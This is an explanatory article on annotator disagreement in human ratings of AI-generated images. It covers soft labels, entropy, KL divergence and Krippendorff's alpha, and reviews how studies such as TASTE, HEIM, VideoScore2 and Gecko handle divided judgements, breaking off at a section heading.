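# Annotator disagreement in subjective human evaluation, and how to model diverse answers instead of averaging them

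## Ratings, labels and what averaging removes

Developers train and test AI systems on the judgements of people who look at images, read comments or compare a system's outputs. Several people usually judge the same item, and they often disagree. Suppose ten people rate each of two images from 1 to 5. The first image gets five 2s and five 4s, and the second gets ten 3s. Both average 3, so the averages don't show that people disagreed about the first image or that nobody rated it 3.

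The common remedies for disagreement are averaging the answers, taking a majority vote, and dropping questions that people answer inconsistently. Each simplifies the dataset but loses the difference between those two images. Researchers in computer vision and in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, have developed methods that preserve this difference. Understanding these methods requires a few terms, three measures of how answers spread, and one measure of agreement.

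### Labels, votes and averages

An *item* is a thing that people judge, such as an image, an image with the prompt that produced it, or a comment. An *annotator* is a person who labels or rates items. An *aspect* is one quality that annotators judge separately. For example, annotators may rate a generated image separately for fidelity to the prompt, visual artefacts and attractiveness, and those who agree about the artefacts may still disagree about the attractiveness.

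*Aggregation* turns several annotators' answers into one. The result is usually a *hard label*, a single answer that developers treat as correct for the item. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, describes hard labels as the more common choice and voting as the standard way to get them, sometimes with more weight for annotators who seem more reliable. Researchers tend to say *majority vote* even when the winning answer has the most votes but not more than half. For the divided image above, the vote is a tie between 2 and 4, so the hard label depends entirely on how the tie is broken.

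A *soft label* keeps the whole distribution. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the simplest form, which is the number of votes for each answer divided by the number of annotators who judged the item. The divided image has a soft label of 0.5 on "2" and 0.5 on "4", and the other image has 1.0 on "3".

The usual aggregate for ratings is the *mean opinion score*, the average of the annotators' ratings of an item. The typical scale is 1 ("bad"), 2 ("poor"), 3 ("fair"), 4 ("good") and 5 ("excellent"). The score is a standard measure of audio and video quality, and *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), sets out how engineers should label such scores.

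*Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) gives the largest standard deviation that ratings can have at each average, which is a measure of how much disagreement a mean opinion score can conceal. On a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of u, the maximum is √(−u² + 6u − 5). It is zero only when u is 1 or 5, so only those averages guarantee agreement. At an average of 3 the maximum is 2, which occurs when half the annotators answer 1 and half answer 5. The divided image has a standard deviation of about 1, half that maximum. At an average of 4 the maximum is still 1.7, since a quarter of the annotators could have answered 1 while the rest answered 5.

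Averaging also treats ordered categories such as "bad", "poor" and "fair" as quantities, as Seufert (2019) points out in *Fundamental Advantages of Considering Quality of Experience Distributions over Mean Opinion Scores*. This assumes that the step from "bad" to "poor" is as large as the step from "fair" to "good", and nobody knows whether it is. The standard deviation depends on the same assumption, so reporting it with the mean does not solve the problem. Seufert recommends reporting the count for every category instead.

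Two of his examples, from an earlier crowdsourced study of service quality, show what the counts add:

| | Bad | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 2 (62 ratings) | 11 | 25 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 2.39 |
| Stimulus 3 (68 ratings) | 13 | 15 | 16 | 21 | 3 | 2.79 |

Stimulus 3 has a somewhat higher mean than stimulus 2, a little below "fair". Yet its most common rating was "good", and fewer than a quarter of its annotators chose "fair". For stimulus 3, 35% of annotators answered "good" or "excellent", compared with 13% for stimulus 2, while about the same share answered "bad" for both (19% and 18%). Readers can compute the means from these counts, but they couldn't recover these differences from the means alone.

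### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Once the distribution of answers is there, it needs a measure of spread. *Entropy* is the usual one. For an item where a share pₖ of the annotators gave answer k, it is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains entropy as average surprise. The image with ten 3s has an entropy of 0 because every annotator gave the same answer, so no answer is surprising. The image with five 2s and five 4s has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip.

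*Cross-entropy* and *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compare two distributions, here the annotators' answers p and a model's prediction q:

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ

KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log₂ (pₖ / qₖ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who expected the distribution q when the answers follow p. It cannot fall below the entropy of p, because the answers vary even when the prediction is perfect. KL divergence is the excess over that minimum, and it is zero when q equals p.

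Take ten annotators who say whether a picture has a visible artefact. Six say yes, three are unsure and one says no. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three answers. Two imaginary models predict the distribution:

| | Yes | Unsure | No | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 (their own entropy) | 0 |
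| Model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.52 |

Both models give "yes" the highest probability, so both count as correct against the majority vote. KL divergence separates them clearly, because model B gives far too much probability to an answer that four in ten people did not choose. A hard label, read as a forecast that everyone will say "yes", scores even worse. It gives "unsure" and "no" zero probability, so the divergence is infinite.

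The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, as *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) notes. Putting model B's prediction first and the annotators' answers second gives 0.35 instead of 0.52. Work on disagreement commonly puts the annotators first. One practical reason, given in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), is that the divergence then differs only by a constant from the cross-entropy that developers minimise when they train on soft labels. Some papers also use natural logarithms, which make every published figure about 30% smaller.

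*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* also describes a soft label that replaces plain vote shares by applying the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, directly to the vote counts. This gives some probability to answers that nobody chose. But when the votes split six, three and one, it raises the 60% share for "yes" to 95%, which is close to a hard label.

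Entropy has two limitations. First, it ignores how far apart the answers are on the scale, so five 3s and five 4s have the same entropy as five 1s and five 5s. The standard deviation of the ratings does reflect that distance, if we assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Second, entropy depends on how many people answered. An image with only one label has zero entropy, whatever other people would have said about it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey of work on text and images, describes two image datasets with very different numbers of labels. Each image has between one and three labels in the crowd-labelled version of LabelMe, a collection of photographs of scenes, and about 51 in CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

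### Krippendorff's alpha

Entropy and KL divergence are calculated for each item. For a whole dataset, researchers often report a single agreement figure, and the obvious choice is the percentage of items on which annotators gave the same answer. This raw agreement can be very misleading when one answer is rare. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes searching a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for passages that rename a gene, where only about 200 of the words and symbols qualify. If two annotators each marked 200 with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

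*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement that one would expect by chance. To get Dₑ for yes/no questions, put all the answers from all annotators into one bag and draw two of them at random. Dₑ is the probability that the two differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, about 0 when they agree no more often than random draws from the bag would, and negative when they agree less often than that.

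The following cases all have two annotators, 100 yes/no items and 90% raw agreement, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. The cases differ only in how common each answer is.

| Both say yes | Both say no | Split | All answers: yes / no | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 / 100 | 0.503 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 180 / 20 | 0.181 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 190 / 10 | 0.095 | −0.05 |

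Suppose two annotators answer "yes" or "no" on 100 items and disagree on 10. If they both said "yes" on 45 items and both said "no" on 45, two random answers would differ half the time, so a disagreement rate of 10% is much better than chance. If they instead both said "yes" on 90 items and never both said "no", each of the ten "no" answers fell on an item that the other annotator had called "yes", and 95% of all answers are "yes". Two people who said "yes" that often without looking at the items would agree about 90% of the time, so the annotators did no better than chance.

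Alpha can be low even when people rarely disagree. If nearly all the items get the same answer, the coefficient depends heavily on the few that don't. This is a problem for someone who needs to find the rare "no" items, because these annotators cannot find them reliably, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether most of the images are acceptable, since they probably are. To tell whether annotators disagree often or one answer dominates, a reader needs the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer alongside alpha.

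For ratings, alpha can also weight each disagreement by its size. The nominal version treats any two different answers as equally far apart, while the interval version uses the squared difference, so a 2 against a 4 counts four times as much as a 2 against a 3. On the two images from the beginning, with ten annotators each, the nominal version gives 0.58 and the interval version gives −0.06. The nominal value is higher because all ten annotators gave one of the images a 3. The interval version compares the spread within each image to the spread overall, and since both images have the same average, the ratings provide no evidence that annotators can tell a better image from a worse one. Such a gap is unusual, and two images are far too few for a real study. In Krippendorff's worked example, with four annotators and twelve items, the nominal version gives 0.74 and the interval version gives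 0.85. An alpha for ratings means little unless the reader knows which version the researchers used.

Artstein reports that computational linguists generally accept agreement values above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower values in some circumstances. He also shows that a fairly high overall value can hide poor agreement on part of the data. Four annotators rated the coherence of a question-answering character's replies from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.79. Alpha was also 0.79 for replies in which the character tried to answer the question, but it was 0.10, hardly better than chance, for the evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell answers from evasions, which raised the overall alpha, but they could not agree on which evasions were more coherent.

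### Disagreement as error and as variation

Alpha measures how much annotators agree, but it doesn't show why they disagree. Careless work, unclear instructions and honest differences of opinion can all produce the same value. How a researcher should respond to a low value depends on the cause, and there are two schools of thought.

Researchers who treat disagreement as error assume that every item has one right answer, which disagreement obscures and a good aggregation method recovers. Uma and colleagues call this possibly the most widely adopted approach to crowdsourced data. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe an observed label as the item's true label plus an error, which comes from the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits and momentary lapses such as fatigue. Agreement matters on this view because, as Artstein explains, the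 written guidelines are supposed to define a correct answer, and annotators who label the same item differently cannot all be giving it. Aggregation can work well, as it does in Phrase Detectives, a large text corpus where annotators decide whether a phrase introduces something new or refers back to something already mentioned. The majority vote there matches the experts' labels in 89.5% of cases, and Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which weights answers by each annotator's estimated reliability, matches them in 98.1%.

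Researchers who treat disagreement as variation hold that many items have more than one reasonable answer, so aggregation has no single truth to recover. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term "human label variation" for this. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She accepts a single right answer where people largely agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird, and she separates variation from errors such as slips of attention. But she considers whether a comment is toxic a different kind of question, on which a majority vote discards information about how people judge. Photographs can also have more than one reasonable label. Uma and colleagues show a LabelMe image with the official label "inside city", which one annotator chose while two others chose "tall building", and they consider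 both acceptable. The Dawid and Skene method improves the match with the official labels in that dataset only from 76.9% to 79.9%. A small gain is to be expected if many of the "wrong" answers were not mistakes, although the method also has few labels per image to work with. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, the true label under this view depends on the annotator as well as the item. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that datasets of human preferences should preserve the variation for its own sake, whether or not it makes models more accurate.

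One dataset can contain both annotator errors and genuine disagreement. When Plank and colleagues studied part-of-speech labels in 2014, they found plain mistakes alongside words whose category even linguists could debate, such as "stone" in "stone lion". More detailed guidelines did not eliminate the debatable cases. Chew and colleagues expect most labelling tasks to contain a similar mixture. For preference data, where annotators choose the better of two AI answers or rate them, Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets. In that analysis, annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases.

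*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) set out to separate errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. For 129 of the 878 distinct labels across the items, no annotator still accepted their own reason, and the researchers counted these labels as errors. Removing them raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. The items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, all supported by a reason that its writer still accepted. The sentence pairs came from a collection selected for disagreement, so the proportions will be different in ordinary data.

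## Why subjective and multi-aspect ratings are avoided

Projects that rate AI-generated images rarely separate errors from differences of opinion as thoroughly as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. Their raters often disagree, especially about beauty, and the projects then choose a procedure that gives one answer per image. They have good reasons to do this, since ratings are expensive and low agreement can mean that the question was bad. But each of the usual procedures hides some of what the raters thought.

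### Early studies of generated images

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written prompt. Researchers usually ask annotators how much the picture looks like a real photograph (*fidelity*) and how well it matches the prompt (*alignment*). *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on such models. Only 20 included human evaluation, and the other 17 relied on automatic measures. Of those 20, only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the annotators agreed.

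Otani and colleagues then ran their own study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website. Three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on both aspects. The images came from four models and three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Images | Alpha for fidelity | Alpha for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (descriptions of photographs) | 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| PartiPrompts (prompts for testing image models) | 5,348 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
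| DrawBench (deliberately difficult prompts) | 800 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

All six values of Krippendorff's alpha are above chance but well below the usual threshold of 0.8. Otani and colleagues suggest that agreement fell on DrawBench because its prompts include long texts, rare words and misspellings, which make the images harder to judge.

Alpha was probably also higher on the COCO set because it included 1,000 real photographs, while the other two sets had none. The photographs averaged 4.49 for fidelity, compared with 3.09 for the best model. Adding obviously better images increases the differences between items, which raises alpha even if the annotators are no more consistent. This would explain why alpha for fidelity, the aspect on which the photographs stood out most, fell by half on PartiPrompts while alpha for alignment fell only slightly.

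Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models*, used the same crowdsourcing method for HEIM, a benchmark that compares 26 models on 12 aspects. At least five people rated each image. The researchers report high agreement on alignment, photorealism and subject clarity. They expected ratings of aesthetics and originality to vary more, and thought that professional artists or legal experts might judge these differently from the public. They therefore drew no strong conclusions from those two ratings alone, but published them because they consider the public's taste worth knowing.

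Automatic measures could not reliably replace human ratings. In HEIM, their correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for photorealism, 0.42 for alignment and only 0.39 for aesthetics. Noise in the human ratings would also lower the correlation, so the aesthetics figure could be due to a poor automatic measure, noisy ratings or both.

### Designers and trained annotators

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, recruited ten professional designers, rather than crowdworkers, to judge posters, logos, flyers and other designs from four recent image models. For each prompt, a designer compared the four results in pairs and chose the better one in each pair. Five designers judged overall preference and four aesthetic criteria. The other five judged overall preference and three criteria about whether the design followed its written description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts.

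The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two people's rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are random and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If tau is t, the two people order a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the pairs of items the same way.

| Criterion | Group | Mean tau | Pairs on which two designers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typography: is the requested text there and correct? | Description | 0.224 | 61% |
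| Spatial accuracy | Description | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Description | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Aesthetics | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Aesthetics | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colour accuracy | Description | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Aesthetics | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typography: is the lettering well designed? | Aesthetics | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | Aesthetics | 0.103 | 55% |

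The designers did better than the 50% expected from random choices on every criterion, and with 80 prompts each the difference is far too large to be luck. Still, they split three to two on 46.6% of the pairs and were unanimous on only 17.3%. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated a tau of 0.14 for people's rankings of sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for crowdworkers' rankings of photo-style generated images.

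Designers agreed more on criteria that they could check against the prompt. For typography, tau was almost twice as high when the question was whether the text was correct as when it was whether the text looked good. But different designers answered the two questions, on different prompts, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the designers did not belong to camps with opposing tastes, but their evidence does not rule out such camps. They found that majority preferences seldom formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The designers produced a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, while random votes would produce one on 21%. However, two opposing camps can also produce no cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share the reverse, the majority preference always matches the ranking shared by the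 three.

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether generated images are factually correct, found much higher agreement, with an alpha of 0.72. Three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. They had first trained together, discussed their disagreements in a pilot round and passed a qualification test. All three gave the same rating in 57% of cases. The highest and lowest ratings were one level apart in another 30% and further apart in the remaining 13%.

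That figure is hard to compare with the others. While rating, the annotators could see an AI judge's findings about the image, which may have made their answers more alike. The figure also combines all three aspects, so it could hide poor agreement on aesthetics, much as Artstein's overall figure hid poor agreement on evasive replies. Yes/no questions about specific facts, such as whether a Japanese shrine gate has the right structure, gave clearer results. Five annotators answered 288 of these questions. They agreed unanimously on 83% and split three to two on only 7%.

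### When a general impression affects every aspect

Separate ratings are useful only if annotators judge each aspect separately. Because of what psychologists call the halo effect, someone who likes an image may rate its colours, composition and anatomy a little higher than they deserve, and someone who dislikes it may rate them a little lower.

If annotators rate six unrelated qualities of an image, and half the variance in each rating comes from how much the annotator likes the image as a whole, any two of the ratings will have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging k ratings with a correlation of r reduces the variance only as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ratings would. For these six ratings, that is about 1.7 independent ratings.

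The halo effect also makes disagreement harder to interpret. Two annotators who differ only in how much they like an image may appear to disagree about all six qualities. If they both like it, they may appear to agree about its anatomy when neither has looked closely at the hands, so a high alpha for an aspect doesn't prove that annotators judged that aspect.

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images on six attributes and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the requested objects were present. Some attributes also correlated with each other, such as composition with the presence of the objects. The same attributes were much less closely related in the ratings of GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024).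 Some of them were correlated in the ratings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024), but its overall rating depended more than people's did on whether the requested objects were present.

Parthasarathy and colleagues take this to mean that people weigh the attributes in a complex way that the AI models had not learned. But the halo effect could produce the same correlations. So could differences between the 14 image generators, because a better generator tends to improve several qualities at once. The study cannot separate these explanations, because only one person rated each pair and that person gave all seven ratings. With one rater per pair, the researchers calculated alpha over the ratings for each generator, which does not show whether two people would agree about the same pair.

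Other results show that annotators can rate some aspects separately instead of basing every rating on a general impression. In Otani and colleagues' study, the model GLIDE scored about 0.8 points higher than LAFITE for fidelity on COCO captions, but about 0.8 points lower for alignment. In HEIM, models trained further on art scored well for aesthetics and poorly for photorealism.

Some projects try to prevent the problem with instructions. Yu and colleagues told annotators that a factual error alone should not lower the rating for image quality. To test whether such instructions work, researchers could have different people rate different aspects of the same images. If two aspects correlate more strongly when one person rates both, that person's general impression is a likely cause. This test would miss an impression that all raters share. Researchers could detect a shared impression by changing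 one quality, such as sharpness, and checking whether the ratings for other qualities also change. TASTE allows neither comparison, because each criterion had its own prompts.

### What the usual responses gain and hide

The simplest alternative is to ask only which image is better overall. This is quick, and the halo effect is no longer a problem because the question asks for the general impression. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that people usually find comparisons easier than ratings and answer them more consistently. They chose ratings anyway, because an image can win a comparison just because its opponent is weak, and because results from different years are hard to compare when the opponents change.

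An overall preference also hides the reasons for it. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a picture scored 1 for factual correctness, 4 for aesthetics and 2 overall. A correct but ugly picture could also score 2, but its developer would need to fix a different problem. The same problem affects AI judges. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's, close to the best of the systems tested. But when asked whether computer-generated human bodies were distorted, it was right only 52% of the time, close to chance, while a human evaluator was right 78% of the time.

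Asking for a single preference doesn't make people agree either. Among the TASTE criteria, overall preference ranked in the middle for agreement. Zhu and colleagues also cite DesignPref, a dataset in which 20 designers gave a single preference between app or website designs, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.25).

Other projects keep several aspects and train annotators until they apply the scale in the same way. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 27,168 generated videos for visual quality, alignment with the prompt and physical plausibility. Its 15 annotators studied examples and did pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos with feedback. Reviewers later checked 10–20% of the data, and annotators had to revise inconsistent work. In two trials with 30 videos each, agreement (alpha) was 0.92 and 0.91 for visual quality, 0.83 and 0.78 for alignment, and 0.83 and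 0.81 for plausibility.

With this training, a "4" means much the same thing whoever gives it, so a project needs fewer ratings per video. The high alpha is partly due to the choice of videos, though, which ranged from crude early work to near-photorealistic clips. Even in the second trial, the annotators' alignment ratings were two or more levels apart on one video in five, and the same was true for plausibility.

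Training also changes what the ratings measure. High agreement among trained annotators shows that they learned the same rules, but untrained viewers might still disagree. If a reviewer "corrects" an honest opinion, the dataset contains the reviewer's opinion instead. He et al. also compared the human scores with an AI model's scores and used the average when the two differed by two points. This applied to 14% of the scores in a sample of 4,951 videos, so some of the final scores are half human and half AI.

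A third approach is to let people disagree and then settle or discard the divided items. In *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), 15 annotators compared pairs of images made from prompts that averaged more than 250 words. Each annotator chose the image that followed the prompt better or declared a tie. An outcome with at least ten votes was final. Otherwise, if at least eight annotators had chosen an image instead of a tie, an image won if at least three quarters of those eight or more had chosen it. Three senior experts decided the remaining cases by majority, and if all three disagreed, the result was a tie.

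The rule gives these results for some possible votes:

| Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | A wins |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | A wins |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | The experts decide |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | The experts decide |

Stating the rule in advance makes the process easy to check and repeat, and the experts review only the difficult cases. But the first two rows get the same hard label, even though "tie" was the most common answer in the second. Image A wins the second row with six of 15 votes, while in the third row it has nine and two experts could still give the win to B.

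Wang and colleagues tested automatic measures only on the 12,832 pairs that did not end in a tie. With 13 images for each of 200 prompts, 15,600 pairs were possible, so they left out as many as 18%. Their test therefore did not penalize a measure for strongly preferring one of two images that people considered equally good. Discarding comparisons that divided annotators can remove even more data. In TASTE, dropping every three-to-two split would remove nearly half the comparisons.

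Averaging is the easiest way to handle disagreement, and it works better than you would expect from the low alphas, because individual errors largely cancel out over hundreds of images. Otani and colleagues averaged the ratings of each image, then averaged those scores for each model. The four models ranked in the same order for fidelity on all three prompt sets, including DrawBench, where alpha was only 0.13.

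Differences between raters don't cancel out as well in small samples. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and 13 generated images, then repeatedly drew a few ratings per image at random. The photographs usually scored higher for alignment, but in some draws the generated images scored higher. More ratings would solve that problem, but the average would still hide differences of taste.

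### The case for avoiding these ratings

Cost is the most obvious reason to ask fewer questions. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per task, so three annotators for each of the 5,000 COCO images cost about $750, and sixty would have cost $15,000. Professionals are much more expensive. The TASTE designers earned about $90 an hour and worked about 145 hours in total, for roughly $13,000, or $1,450 for each criterion with its 80 prompts. A team with a fixed budget may learn more from one question about many images than from nine questions about a few.

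Low agreement can also make results harder to reproduce, because a second team with different annotators or prompts may rank the same models differently. Otani and colleagues say in one place that a stable ranking of their models needed more than 100 prompts, and in another that it needed more than 500. Many of the papers they surveyed used fewer than 100 images per model. With samples that small, it is safer to ask a question that people answer consistently.

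Developers also have to make a single choice, such as which model to release or which image to show, and many training methods need one score per image. If the ratings of separate aspects conflict, someone has to decide how much each aspect counts. These are reasons to combine the ratings at the end, but a team can do that without deleting the originals, which cost almost nothing to keep once it has paid for them.

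The best argument for dropping a question is that low agreement can reveal a fault in it. The TASTE designers also marked whether each image had no hallucination, a minor one or a major one, where a hallucination is content that did not follow from the prompt. This sounds more factual than a question about taste, yet alpha was only 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other, slightly lower than for their overall preferences. On more than half the images, the designers split only between "none" and "minor". Some designers marked major hallucinations in 3% of images, others in up to 26%. They seem to have drawn the boundaries in different places, and Zhu and colleagues suggest a more precise definition. Averaging these answers would have hidden the fault. In a pilot study, Otani and colleagues found that more specific questions raised agreement.

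However, low agreement does not always mean a question is bad. If researchers required an alpha of 0.8, they would reject both of Otani and colleagues' questions and even the combined ratings in KnowVis. The lowest agreement in TASTE was on colour harmony, which designers had named in interviews as a separate part of judging a design. Their answers were still better than chance. Dropping that question would make the dataset look more consistent, but its users would no longer know that professional designers often disagree about colour.

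## Designing the questions and choosing the annotators

A team that gets low agreement on a question can try asking it differently before dropping it. The answer format, the choice of annotators and the number of ratings per item all affect how much disagreement a dataset shows. They also limit later analysis, which cannot recover opinions that were never collected.

### Matching the format to the aspect

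Many projects use the same 1-to-5 scale or the same kind of yes/no question for every aspect they evaluate. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether annotators agree more when the format suits the aspect. Six professional annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images from three text-to-image models. Each comparison used 30 prompts, and all six annotators used every format.

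For visual artefacts, the annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 and painted over the faulty areas with a digital brush, which gave a second score equal to the share of the image's pixels they painted. For lettering, they answered yes or no to whether the text was correct, rated it from 1 to 5, and judged each requested word separately, also marking places where extra text appeared. The word-by-word score was the number of correct words minus the number of places with extra text, divided by the number of requested words, with a minimum of zero. If the prompt asks for "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the image has "OPEN 24 HUORS", the word-by-word score is two thirds, while a strict yes/no question would score it zero.

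The last comparison covered landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, which annotators may not know. Annotators judged these with and without three automatically retrieved reference images.

| Aspect | Format | Alpha (95% interval) | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) | 62.2% |
| Artefacts | Brush | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) | 0% |
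| Lettering | Yes/no | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) | 28.8% |
| Lettering | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 18.8% |
| Lettering | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) | 3.9% |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes/no | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) | – |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes/no with references | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) | – |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Rating with references | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) | – |

The clearest improvement was in the share of "unsure" answers, which is not in the table. It fell from 63% without reference images to 2.5% with them. Most of the annotators who were unsure had not known what the landmark or character looked like. The increase in alpha is less certain because the intervals overlap, and it may be partly due to all six annotators seeing the same three images. If the program retrieves unrepresentative paintings by Van Gogh, the annotators will agree with each other but all misjudge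 the style.

For lettering, more than half of the improvement came from replacing the yes/no question with an ordinary rating, which allows partial credit. Judging each word raised alpha further, from 0.81 to 0.89, but the intervals for those two values also overlap.

The most impressive-looking result, the fall in extreme disagreements about artefacts from 62.2% to 0%, is at least partly due to how extreme disagreement is defined. Eldesokey and colleagues count a disagreement as extreme when the highest and lowest scores are at least 40% of the scale apart. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 2 and 4 are enough. With the brush, the areas two annotators paint have to differ in size by at least 40% of the image, and artefacts are rarely that large. In a later test of four models, the average artefact scores were between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1, which implies that annotators painted less than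 1% of a typical image. If one annotator paints a deformed hand that covers 3% of the image and another paints nothing, they disagree completely about the hand, but the difference is less than a tenth of the threshold. Yes/no questions have the opposite problem, because every disagreement spans the whole scale and counts as extreme.

Alpha doesn't depend on this threshold, so its increase from 0.39 to 0.82 is better evidence that the brush helped. Still, it only shows that annotators painted areas of similar size. Two people who paint equally large areas in opposite corners agree perfectly by this measure. Area also doesn't measure severity, as a rating does. A sixth finger covers very few pixels but can ruin a picture. This weakens the conclusion Eldesokey and colleagues draw from the near-perfect scores, that recent models have largely solved the problem of artefacts.

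Their final evaluation uses the brush for artefacts, single words for lettering, and reference images for landmarks, styles and names. It still rates aesthetic quality on an ordinary scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers did not test an alternative. Their results are good evidence that some disagreement comes from vague questions, but they cover only aspects that annotators can point to in the image or check against a reference.

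### How the format changes which model wins

A format that raises agreement can also change the ranking of the models. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 judgements of how well images from four models matched their prompts. Annotators used four formats: rating the match from 1 to 5, marking which words of the prompt the image showed correctly, answering yes/no questions derived from the prompt, and comparing two images side by side.

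Across the four models and two sets of prompts, alpha averaged 0.73 for the word-by-word format, 0.69 for the yes/no questions, 0.60 for the ratings and about 0.47 for the side-by-side comparisons. But smaller questions did not always increase agreement. On prompts from existing datasets, annotators agreed more on ratings than on yes/no questions for two of the four models.

These are the average scores on the prompts from existing datasets, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

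| Model | Word by word | Rating | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better than Imagen in the first two columns, but Imagen did better in the third and in the side-by-side comparisons. All four differences were statistically significant, so more data of the same kind would not have resolved the conflict between the formats. On a second set of prompts, which the researchers wrote to test particular skills such as counting, Imagen did better in all four formats.

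One of their examples shows how a precise question can go wrong. The prompt was "A bridge with no cars on it", and the negation led to a question about whether there were cars. Annotators could agree perfectly on the answer even though it was the wrong question. Three of the four models got full marks in the word-by-word format and in the ratings, but only 0.5 on the yes/no questions.

Wiles and colleagues also tried keeping only the prompts on which annotators agreed reasonably well in all three formats that judge one image at a time. This left 531 of about 1,000 prompts from existing datasets and 725 of about 1,000 from their own set. The formats' results then conflicted less, and on the researchers' own prompts all the formats ranked the models in the same order. But the discarded prompts tended to require special knowledge, such as what a bottle of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru looks like,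 or a subjective judgement, such as whether a sculpture is "futuristic". The researchers acknowledge that some of these prompts were meaningful. People who use image generators do ask for futuristic sculptures, and they can't choose a model for that from a ranking based only on the remaining prompts.

### Choosing between images or rating them

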